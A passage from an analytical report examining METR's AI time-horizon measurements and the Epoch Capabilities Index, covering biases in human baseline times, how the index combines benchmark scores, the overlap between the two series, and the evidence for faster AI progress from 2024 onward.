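Witkin considers the human times the most serious weakness in METR's work. He objects that METR timed very few people, drew them from its own network and paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. He says there were around three successful attempts per HCAST task. The true average for timed tasks is a little higher, about 3.5 across HCAST and RE-Bench, because 21 HCAST tasks had no recorded time. That is still a small number, and more attempts by similar people would reduce the random error but not any bias they share.

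The objection about pay is weaker. In the four-hour example, an extra hour of work earns $100 but may cost the $400 bonus for finishing first, so working slowly pays only for someone with little chance of being fastest. Kwa and colleagues worried instead that contractors had an incentive to guess quickly or give up and move on to better-paid tasks. Because METR counts only successes, giving up affects the recorded times differently from working slowly but finishing.

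METR's January note addresses some of the same points as Witkin, though it does not mention Witkin. In it, METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors, and that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. METR argues that it applied its conventions consistently and that the long-run slope matters more than any one model's horizon. Consistency keeps c the same for every model but does not make k equal to 1. METR has since revised the time estimates of 26 tasks and studied the effects of noise, but neither step shows how people outside its network would perform.

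In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from one of METR's own code repositories and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained the code. The contractors took five to 18 times longer. Three problems that each took a maintainer five minutes took contractors 69 to 93 minutes. A fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes, and a contractor spent 113 minutes on it without producing an acceptable solution. The gap was narrower on this longer problem, so using maintainers' times could change the slope of the trend as well as its level. Four problems are far too few to estimate k, but they show that the human time for a task can depend heavily on who does it. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but not the maintainers'. METR now advises readers to think of its task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

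How often humans fail at tasks can matter as much as how long they take. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online reanalysis of METR's data, looks for the task length at which a model's success rate falls below that of METR's contractors. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The difference arises largely because the curves of success rate against task length have similar slopes for models and humans, so a small shift in one curve moves their crossing point a long way. If both slopes stayed constant and the human curve were 72% as steep as the models' curve, a 6.8-month doubling time for the 50% horizon would give a 1.9-month doubling time for the crossing point.

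That reanalysis assumes that contractors' failures fairly measure human ability, which METR doubts. Its contractors had a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although they could work for up to eight hours. METR attributes this mostly to its pay scheme and to people who lacked the right expertise or lost interest. The 1.9-month figure is therefore a poor guide to the pace of progress, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which attempts an analyst counts.

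Witkin accepts that METR's chart shows AI getting better at software engineering, but thinks it gives no useful information about how much or how fast. This goes too far about the pace. For the true doubling time to be twice the measured one, k would have to be 2, and the ratio of recorded to true time would have to grow 600-fold between a one-minute task and a ten-hour task. A k between 0.8 and 1.2 is easier to believe, since the ratio would then change by a factor of about 3.6 over that range. With k in that range, a measured doubling time of five months would mean a true one of between four and six months. Witkin's criticism is stronger against the horizon of any one model, which could easily be several times too high or too low if the people METR timed were unusual.

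### Time horizons in other domains

In July 2025 METR published a comparison of time horizons across nine domains. The comparison used METR's own suite and other sources, including AIME (mathematics contests), GPQA (science questions), Video-MME (understanding video), OSWorld (using a computer through its screen) and data on Tesla's self-driving software. METR found exponential trends in other domains similar to the one in software, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen.

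A gap of 40 to 100 times is far larger than the usual errors in human times, so visual computer use is probably much harder for models. The similar trends are weaker evidence about pace. In the comments under Witkin's article in Transformer, a reader argued that some sceptics had expected the exponential trend to hold only in software, and that METR's study had probably proved them wrong. Witkin replied that many of the human times were annotators' guesses, that the benchmarks were unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies were training their models heavily for all of them. He said this left "too many correlated sources of error" for the other domains to back up METR's result. If annotators in several fields make errors with a similar k, their doubling times will all be wrong by the same proportion.

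The reader's narrower point, that progress outside software is also exponential, does not depend much on accurate timing. Under the formula above, a timing error changes the doubling time, but the trend remains exponential. METR's study can therefore support exponential growth in several domains even if the human times are too inaccurate to determine the growth rate.

The comparison is also not independent of the ECI, because both depend on METR's human times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* states that Epoch takes its time-horizon scores directly from METR's analysis.

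### What evaluators should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, includes guidance on describing human baselines, the measured times or scores of people on the same task. Under the standard, evaluators should report the number of participants, their results, the conditions in which they worked and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. If evaluators have no human baseline, they should explain why, offer another point of comparison and justify it. If that comparison comes from experts' judgement, they should describe how they obtained that judgement.

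The standard's questions are also useful for software and cyber tasks, which it does not cover. METR's papers answer most of these questions for the timed tasks, including how people worked and why METR uses the geometric mean. They say less about how researchers made each estimate. UK AISI's post says how much of the suite has recorded times and warns about the longest tasks, but it does not give the number of experts timed or explain how others made their estimates.

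Better reporting would make a shared error easier to suspect, but to measure it, the two groups would need to exchange tasks. UK AISI's experts could estimate the lengths of METR tasks that already have several recorded times, and METR's researchers could do the same for UK AISI's tasks. Evaluators could then plot the logarithm of estimated time against the logarithm of recorded time for each group. A slope above 1 would mean that the estimates grow proportionally faster than the recorded times as tasks get longer. If both slopes were well above 1, the two series would probably share an error that makes progress look too fast. The test would work best on tasks short enough for people to finish, so evaluators would still have to assume that the same pattern holds for tasks of 10 or 20 hours.

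## The Epoch Capabilities Index, which takes METR's results as an input

Most of the benchmarks in the ECI do not rely on human completion times, so the index could in principle be used to check METR's trend without repeating METR's timing errors. But sometime between late 2025 and September 2026, Epoch began including METR's time horizons in the index. This probably has little effect on how fast the index rises. The overlap matters far more when someone converts ECI scores into time horizons, because the conversion rate comes from METR's data.

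### How Epoch combines the scores

Epoch AI models the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's ECI, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model should score 50% when C_m equals D_b. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well, but only within a narrow range of ECI. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has models solve unusual machine-learning problems.

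Before fitting the equation, Epoch AI puts every benchmark's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Where guessing earns points, Epoch sets the score expected from guessing to zero. With four answer options, for example, guessing gives 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 60%. Epoch also corrects for known faulty questions, which lower the highest score a model can reach. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had a 43% error rate in its three easier tiers, so a raw score of 30% on those tiers becomes 30 / 57, or about 53%.

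A model often has several results on one benchmark, for instance at different levels of reasoning effort. Epoch takes the highest result among versions with the same name and release date. This captures the upper end of what a model can do. It also slightly favours models tested in many settings, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Epoch drops models with fewer than four scores and models released before 2023. According to its more recent description of the method, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range are little help in estimating a model's ability, since a model that gets 99% on an easy test could be slightly or far above the test's level.

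The index can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. In this invented example, only model B took both benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested | 130 |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 150 |
| Model C | Not tested | 50% | 170 |

Suppose both slopes equal 1. A score of p puts a model ln(p / (1 − p)) units above the benchmark's difficulty. Model A's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty. B is 1.39 units above the easy benchmark and 1.39 below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 2.77 units harder. C's capability equals the hard benchmark's difficulty, so C is 2.77 units above A. Fixing A at 130 and B at 150 puts C at 170.

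C's result depends heavily on B's score. If B's score on the hard benchmark had been wrongly recorded as 30%, that benchmark would look easier and C would drop to 162, even though C's own score was unchanged. C's result also depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark's slope were half as steep, C would be at 190. The example assumes the slopes because four scores are too few to estimate them along with everything else. With hundreds of models and many overlapping tests, Epoch can estimate all three quantities at once, and a single wrong score affects the results less.

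Epoch now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible scores for each model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores are fixed to set the scale. Every other model's range describes its position relative to those two. Epoch fits everything jointly, and it warns that new data can therefore slightly shift the scores of models whose own results have not changed. A revision by METR could thus change the scores of models that METR has never tested.

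### Where the inputs come from

Epoch AI's list of September 2026 divides the 59 benchmarks by source.

| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own tests | 13 | GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, MirrorCode |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-2, GDPval, METR Time Horizons |
| AI developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, Cybench |

Developers may report only their better results. Epoch AI says it limits this problem by using its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. Most of the 14 developer-reported benchmarks are also old and easy, so they help to estimate the scores of models from 2023 but have little effect on those of the newest models.

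The count of 59 depends partly on how people divide their tests into benchmarks. FrontierMath accounts for four entries, although a new version replaces the old one wherever a model has taken both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. METR's HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA tasks, by contrast, enter as a single benchmark. If Epoch listed the three separately, they would count about three times as much, without adding any information.

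Epoch left METR's horizons out of the index at launch, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did not include them in the 38 benchmarks it used in late 2025. By June 2026 the index had 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview, and by September it had 59, including METR's. Epoch gives no date for the addition. An ECI chart from 2025 is therefore a better check on METR's results than one from late 2026.

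Epoch's own tests also include MirrorCode, a benchmark it built with METR. METR presented early results in April 2026, including one in which an agent rebuilt a 16,000-line program. At least two of the 59 inputs therefore involve METR, one because it uses METR's published results and the other because METR worked on the tasks with Epoch.

Epoch does not explain how it converts time horizons, which are durations, into scores between 0 and 1. The method could matter. If the top of the scale were 16 hours, dividing each horizon by 16 hours would give a model with a four-hour horizon a score of 0.25, while a logarithmic scale starting at one minute would give it about 0.8. Dividing would put most models released before 2025 near zero, while the logarithmic scale would spread them out. Epoch could avoid this problem by using METR's average success rates, but it says it takes the horizons themselves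 from METR's analysis.

It is also unclear which version of METR's data Epoch uses. Epoch describes around eight runs per task, as in METR's original work, but METR now does six. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% when METR changed its tasks, so mixing old and new estimates would distort comparisons between models.

### How much METR's results can move the index

If a model had scores on all 59 benchmarks and each counted equally, METR's would have a weight of 1/59. For a model with only four scores, the weight would be 1/4. What matters for independence is how far an error in METR's result carries over into the index. Treat the index as a weighted average of METR's score and the average of the other scores, and assume that their errors are unrelated. The correlation between the index's error and METR's error is then

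ρ = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²r²)

Here w is METR's weight and r is the typical error of the other scores' average, divided by METR's typical error. If the other benchmarks share most of their errors, averaging them reduces the error only a little and r could be close to 1. If all their errors are unrelated and equally large, averaging makes r much smaller, and the formula simplifies to 1/√n for a model with n scores.

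| Number of scores | METR's weight | ρ if the others' average is as noisy as METR's score | ρ if all errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1/59 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 1/7 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The middle row is the most realistic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores for 179 models, or about seven each. Leading models probably have more, since more groups want to test them. With a ρ of 0.16 to 0.38, the index and METR's series would count as roughly 1.4 to 1.7 independent measurements of the same model. The index covers 264 models, but METR has tested only a few dozen, so its results affect most models' scores only through the estimated difficulty of benchmarks.

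Equal weights are a convenient simplification. In the real fit, a score's influence depends on how sharply its benchmark separates models and how noisy its results are. If the benchmark's properties are already known, the weight of a score is approximately proportional to

(α_b / σ_b)² × μ(1 − μ)

where σ_b measures the benchmark's noise and μ is the model's expected score. This follows from Epoch AI's equations for the average score and its spread. At equal noise, ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 gives it about seven times the weight of WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, for a model that scores 50% on both. A score of 95% carries only about a fifth of the weight of a score of 50%.

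METR's share could therefore be much larger than an equal split among benchmarks would give it. For a model with seven scores of 50% and equal noise, METR's result would carry just over half the weight if its benchmark had ARC-AGI's slope and the other six had WeirdML's. That is an extreme case, but METR's horizons track other measures of capability closely, which suggests low noise and an above-average weight. For the newest models, the weight also depends on whether Epoch's conversion puts their scores near the top of the scale.

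However, the index can absorb the timing errors that would do most harm to METR's own trend. Suppose recorded horizons follow h_r = c·h^k, so that a k above 1 makes progress look too fast. Taking logarithms gives

log h_r = log c + k·log h

If Epoch's conversion keeps scores roughly in line with log h on the scale of the S-shaped curve, the fit can absorb c by changing the benchmark's difficulty and k by changing its slope, so the models' capability scores would barely change. Errors that affect particular models would still affect those capability scores. For instance, a poor scaffold could lower one model's horizon, or badly estimated long tasks could inflate the horizons of only the newest models.

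One could test directly whether the index's trend depends on METR's data by removing METR Time Horizons and MirrorCode, refitting the index, rescaling it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet again scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and comparing the results. If the yearly gain stayed the same, the trend would not depend on METR's data. If mainly the newest models' scores changed, METR's results would be influencing the part of the chart that readers care about most. Nobody appears to have published such a refit, although the code is public. A refit would also help readers judge the claim in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the index and METR's horizons show consistent accelerations in 2024.

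*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes 100 refits, each with a random part of the benchmarks left out. The median gain was 0.54 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the refits fell between 0.43 and 0.64. No single benchmark seems to drive the trend. But dropping benchmarks at random rarely removes all the software tests together, so the refits do not show how much the trend depends on software as a whole.

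The paper's original fit also did not use METR's results. One unit in that fit equals about 24 points on the present ECI scale, so its leading models gained about 13 points a year overall and about 16 a year after early 2024. Epoch AI now estimates a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024. Adding METR's time horizons has evidently not made the index rise much faster, though Epoch changed many other inputs over the same period and the dates do not match exactly.

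### Google DeepMind's funding and the paper's main results

Epoch owns the index, but Google DeepMind paid for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and two of the paper's five authors, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, work there. This is a possible conflict of interest because Google's models appear in the index. The public code limits the risk, since others can see how Epoch turns scores into rankings. The funding does not in itself connect the index to METR.

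The paper compares its capability scores with the horizons that Kwa and colleagues published. The researchers fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that appeared in both datasets, then tested it on the rest. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. The formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

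where C is the capability score in the paper's original units. METR's data played no part in estimating C, so this agreement was not built in. But both measures rise over time, and any two such series will tend to have a high R². How they differ on individual models is more informative.

| Model | Capability score | Horizon from the formula (minutes) | METR's original estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
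| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 1.60 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 |

The formula's predictions are well below METR's estimates for both Claude models and above them for the two newest OpenAI models. The models' settings may differ between the two datasets, but the mix of tasks could also explain the pattern. The paper finds that Claude models do better at programming than their overall capability predicts and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying places from images. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so skill at programming would raise a model's METR estimate more than its score on an index that covers many subjects.

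These misses are evidence that METR's tasks did not dominate the index at the start, since it would then have matched METR's results for Claude models more closely. Now that Epoch includes METR's horizons, part of any future match will be automatic, because a long horizon itself raises a model's ECI.

The researchers also checked whether developers had trained their models towards popular tests, which could affect both series. They made one estimate of capabilities from benchmarks that major developers had reported and another from benchmarks they had not. Scores were only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about three ECI points, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large. This comparison could still miss general training on software problems, which would raise scores on METR's tasks and on programming benchmarks that no developer had reported.

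### Horizons inferred from the index

As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI says that a five-point gain in ECI corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The paper's formula gives a similar figure of about 4.5 ECI points per doubling (ln 2 / 3.69 = 0.19 of the paper's units).

At 14 points a year, the rule gives 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. METR's own doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, also 4.3 months. This looks like impressive confirmation, but the rule comes from METR's horizons in the first place. Suppose METR's horizon doubles every D years and the index rises by s points a year. Someone who compares the two will find that a doubling takes s × D points. Dividing that number by the index's speed gives

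(s × D) / s = D

The index's rate of increase cancels out, leaving METR's doubling time. Any measure that rose steadily over the same period, such as the number of days from 1 January 2023 to a model's release, would give the same result. The calculation also reproduces METR's errors. If timing errors make a true doubling time of D look like D/k, the rule will also give D/k, even though the index had absorbed the error.

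Inferred horizons add information only if the index changes pace after the calibration. If the index started to rise by 20 points a year, the rule would imply that horizons were doubling every three months. The faster rise would be evidence that models were improving more quickly on benchmarks. Concluding that horizons were also growing faster would require assuming that each doubling still corresponded to a five-point rise.

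That assumption is shaky. METR's doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on its old tasks and 89 days on its new ones. At 14 ECI points a year, that is about 4.2 and 3.4 points per doubling. These numbers are approximate because the start dates differ by some months, but METR's change of tasks alone would alter the conversion by nearly a fifth. The paper's main text translates the yearly gain into a doubling time of around five months, but the calculation in a footnote gives about four.

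Predictions for single models are less certain still. Aigazine, a news aggregator, reported that Epoch had used the index to predict horizons of about 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with an R² of 0.92. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.8 hours, nearly twice the prediction. METR's confidence interval included both figures, so the gap does not refute the conversion. The gap is again in the direction expected for a Claude model.

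A statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch made similar predictions from the version of the index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fits a line to past models, with an R² above 0.99 for 50% horizons, and predicts a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR could not check the 50% prediction because its longest task took people about 30 hours. When METR tested an early version of the model, the 80% horizon was three hours and six minutes, a little over half the prediction.

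The consultant, who now works on the ECI, argues in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* that this was not a fair test, because Anthropic's score described the later launch version. This explanation is plausible, since the UK AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cyber tests. But there is no METR result for the launch version, so the prediction remains untested.

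The same article shows how much an inferred horizon can depend on the choice of benchmarks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated the model's score from 11 evaluations, down from 25 for earlier launches. The scores of older models on its chart also changed slightly. When the consultant repeated the analysis, the inferred 50% horizon of Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 hours to 33.8, and its 80% horizon from 5.5 hours to 4.6.

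## Epoch's comparison of four measures of acceleration

In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best score on the ECI had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, and called this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. In April 2026 Epoch examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The other three overlap in data and subject, so their agreement is good evidence of faster progress in mathematics and programming but much weaker evidence of faster progress in general.

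### The two breaks in 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had proposed the method behind the ECI partly to detect sudden accelerations, which some researchers expect once AI systems automate AI research. For the December study, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where they meet, and chose the date that gave the smallest squared errors.

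| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| ECI points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The headline figure of 90% is thus 85% rounded up, and the true increase could be as small as 30% or large enough to triple the pace. The bent line did better than a single straight line on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The Bayes factor on one of them was 5.7, which is moderate support for some acceleration. Epoch did not test a smooth exponential curve in this study, so the result does not show that the change was sudden. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* also warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, although leaving them out hardly changed the conclusions.

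The ECI result matches METR's only loosely. Growth that is 40% faster would cut a seven-month doubling time to five months, and 90% faster growth would cut it to 3.7. The 40% figure is near the bottom of the ECI's range, and October 2024 falls outside the ECI's interval for the date. The two results may still agree, since Epoch gives no interval for METR's break. Shared inputs probably explain little of this first match, because Epoch left METR's horizons out of the index at launch.

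Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI. The fitting method may account for the gap, because a method that forces its lines to meet can date a jump in September several months too early. In trend lines that Epoch fitted in September 2026, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models and rises 7.8 points a year faster. If extended backwards, the two lines meet 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024.

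### The April 2026 study

In its new study, Epoch AI compared the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon from TH1.1, a combined mathematics index and an index made from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure, giving the score y as a function of t, the years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Constant within each group |
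| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break between them | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Increases, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Increases by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Increases in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Increases by the same percentage each year |
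| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For METR's series, y is the natural logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. Under the quadratic curve, the doubling time is ln 2 / (b + 2ct) and keeps shrinking. If b were 1 and c were 0.25, the doubling time would fall from 8.3 months at the start to 4.2 months two years later.

A curve with more parameters can always follow past data more closely, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models, measured its errors on later ones, added one more observation and repeated the process. The first round ended in January 2024 for METR's series, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. They chose in advance to rank the curves by their typical error over the next six months.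 They also dropped single models, or blocks of days, to see whether a different curve would rank first.

A developer that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two turned the records into daily values. The broad conclusions held in all four, so they do not depend on which models are counted. But all four versions used the same underlying tests.

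The reasoning split did best across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The split also used outside knowledge of which models reason, and Epoch tested it after the change had happened, so its success is less impressive than a correct forecast from early 2024 would have been.

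For WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best.

### Why three out of four is not three votes

Epoch AI's list of ECI inputs from September 2026 contains most of the data behind the other three measures.

| Measure | Main data | ECI input in September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | TH1.1 tasks | Yes |
| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath | Yes |
| | MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions | No |
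| WeirdML V2 index | WeirdML V2 | Yes |

The list is five months newer than the study, so Epoch may have added METR's horizons to the index in between. The overlap between the ECI and the mathematics index is clearer. The mathematics index uses models' results on individual questions and the ECI uses one score per benchmark, but much of the data comes from the same benchmarks. If a mistake in how Epoch ran a model on FrontierMath lowered its score, both measures would be too low for that model.

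METR collected its data separately, so its result adds more to the ECI's evidence of acceleration than the mathematics index does. But most of METR's tasks involve software, and the ECI also includes programming benchmarks. All three measures cover many of the same models, and Epoch applied the same curves to each, with the same division between reasoning and other models.

Some of the agreement also comes from the scaling. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 20 points apart on the mathematics index, as on the ECI. The models came out 413 days apart, so both indices must rise by an average of 17.7 points a year between them, regardless of how fast mathematical ability improved. A reader can still compare the pace before and after a break within one index, but similar slopes on the two indices are little evidence that the abilities they measure improved at similar rates.

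WeirdML V2 is also an input to the ECI, but testing it separately was still useful because an acceleration in the ECI can hide a benchmark that did not speed up. Suppose an index gave equal weight to ten benchmarks, and nine of them went from eight points a year to 16 while the tenth stayed at eight. The index would go from eight points a year to 15.2, and its chart would not show the exception. The WeirdML index uses results from that benchmark alone, so an acceleration elsewhere in the ECI cannot change it.

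### How strong the WeirdML exception is

WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such a restricted setting, which could explain why progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up. Epoch also warns that it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break in the trend reliably.

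In another analysis, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the benchmark's creator converts its scores into METR-style time horizons. GPT-4 had a horizon of 24 minutes in June 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 1.9 hours a year later, which implies a doubling time of about 5.3 months. But the 95% interval for GPT-4 runs from four to 51 minutes. If Claude's estimate is held fixed, that interval implies a doubling time between 2.5 and about ten months, so a large acceleration after 2024 is still possible.

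The estimated horizon on WeirdML jumped to 6.2 hours with o1-preview in September 2024, then grew to 37.7 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. After the jump, it doubled every 6.5 months, slightly slower than the central estimate for the year before. WeirdML may therefore have had the jump that came with reasoning models without the faster growth that followed on the other three measures.

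One line through all these horizons gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's 4.3 months since 2023. This does not independently confirm METR's pace, because METR supports WeirdML and the horizons follow METR's approach. More importantly, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* explains, language models predicted how long each task would take a human researcher because the creator could not afford to time people. Those predictions could contain the same kind of length-dependent error as expert estimates.

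### Possible reasons for the agreement

The simplest explanation is a real change in how developers build models. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by adding reasoning training to the base model behind DeepSeek-V3, so comparing the two helps show the effect of that training. In Epoch AI's data, R1 scores 6.6 ECI points above V3, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. METR's horizon is 18 minutes for V3 and 27 for R1, an increase of only about half a doubling, and the intervals are wide and overlap. Epoch's rule of thumb of five ECI points per doubling predicts about 46 minutes for R1. Reasoning training seems to have helped on both measures, but less on METR's tasks than on the index.

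However, some of the acceleration began before reasoning models. On the ECI, the best score rose from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 127.6 (GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024), about 1.3 points a year. The best non-reasoning score then rose to 137.6 by February 2025, about 11 points a year. The early scores are uncertain by several points, but a similar change appears in the METR data that Epoch AI used in December. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, reached 19 minutes in June 2024, more than twice the previous best. Its October version reached 30 minutes, ahead of o1-preview at 22.

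Epoch acknowledges that the division between reasoning and other models is imprecise. Around the same time, developers used more computing power to answer each question and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results during training. The increase in reinforcement learning might explain why some non-reasoning models also improved quickly, but these scores cannot show which change mattered most.

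A second explanation is that the acceleration was real but limited to some kinds of task. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. WeirdML, the exception, complicates this explanation because a program marks its code too. If training explains the exception, acceleration must depend on how closely a test resembles the training tasks, including the tools and number of attempts allowed, as well as on whether a program can mark it.

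Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a January 2026 finding that benchmark scores correlate well even across domains. This makes it plausible that some gains in mathematics and code spill over to other work. It does not show that progress in other domains accelerated, because two sets of scores can rank models in nearly the same order while one improves at a steady pace and the other speeds up.

The acceleration could also be a measurement artefact. Suppose models' factual knowledge always improves by eight points a year and their reasoning by 16. If an index used knowledge tests until 2024 and reasoning tests afterwards, its pace would double even though neither ability had sped up. The ECI could have this problem because many of its newer benchmarks reward long reasoning. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark, so its mix of tests would not change, and its steady line fits this explanation just as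 well as it fits narrow training.

The mathematics index is some evidence against a shift from knowledge to reasoning, because it has always consisted of mathematics problems. However, it also moved to newer and harder tests, and MATH Level 5 is the only one of its four main benchmarks that predates 2024.

The timing of the break in METR's series is evidence against its being an artefact. An artificial break would most likely appear at the join between SWAA and HCAST, but GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was already far longer than any SWAA task. The best models had therefore passed this point well before October 2024, although the short tasks still affect the curves fitted to later models.

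The flat stretch that Fithian found, where tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, does not explain the break either. It should have made horizons grow quickly up to 30 minutes and more slowly after that. In the December data, horizons doubled about every eight months from GPT-4 to the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 30 minutes, and about every four months from there to Claude Opus 4.5. These figures depend on the choice of models, but they show faster growth after 30 minutes, the opposite of what a flat stretch would cause.

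A general improvement, narrow training and a changing mix of tests could each explain part of the result. The evidence favours a real change in mathematics and programming, and the changing mix of tests is more likely to have exaggerated the break in the ECI than the one in METR's measure.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most useful check would be to run open-weight models from 2022 and 2023, which anyone can still download, on WeirdML V2 and other tests that are easy enough for them to score above zero. This would add data from the period before reasoning models without changing the questions.

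| Observation | General improvement | Training aimed at mathematics and code | Changing mix of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests in many subjects, run on models from 2022 onwards | Most speed up in 2024 | Mainly mathematics and code speed up | Few or none speed up |
| Tasks that people must mark, with a long record | Speed up | Speed up little | Speed up little if the tasks stay the same |
| The same base model with and without reasoning training | Gains in most subjects | Gains mainly in mathematics and code | Larger gains on newer tests than on older ones |

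A refit of the ECI without METR's data could also leave out WeirdML V2 and the mathematics benchmarks. If the 2024 break then disappeared, the acceleration might still be real but limited to the subjects Epoch had removed.

Epoch's separate mathematics and software indices can show that a particular model is unusually strong in one subject, but not that progress in a subject has sped up over several years. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method makes each of them rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

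### The trend since April 2026

The ECI's recent gain of 14 points a year comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 trend line for reasoning models. The line for non-reasoning models, from March 2023 to February 2025, rose six points a year. Epoch used no models from before 2023, so the result does not depend on the least certain scores. But it fitted a straight line to each group without testing other curves again, and it counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

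GPT-6 Astra then provided a small test of the new trend. The trend line predicted a score of 165.3 (90% interval: 162 to 171) for early September, when OpenAI began to release the model, and Epoch AI gave it 166. The faster pace had therefore lasted for two years, which makes it less likely that the acceleration was a brief burst in 2024. A lasting change in training would produce this result, but so would an index that kept adding tests in the subjects where reasoning models improve fastest.

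## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber series and its refit of METR's data

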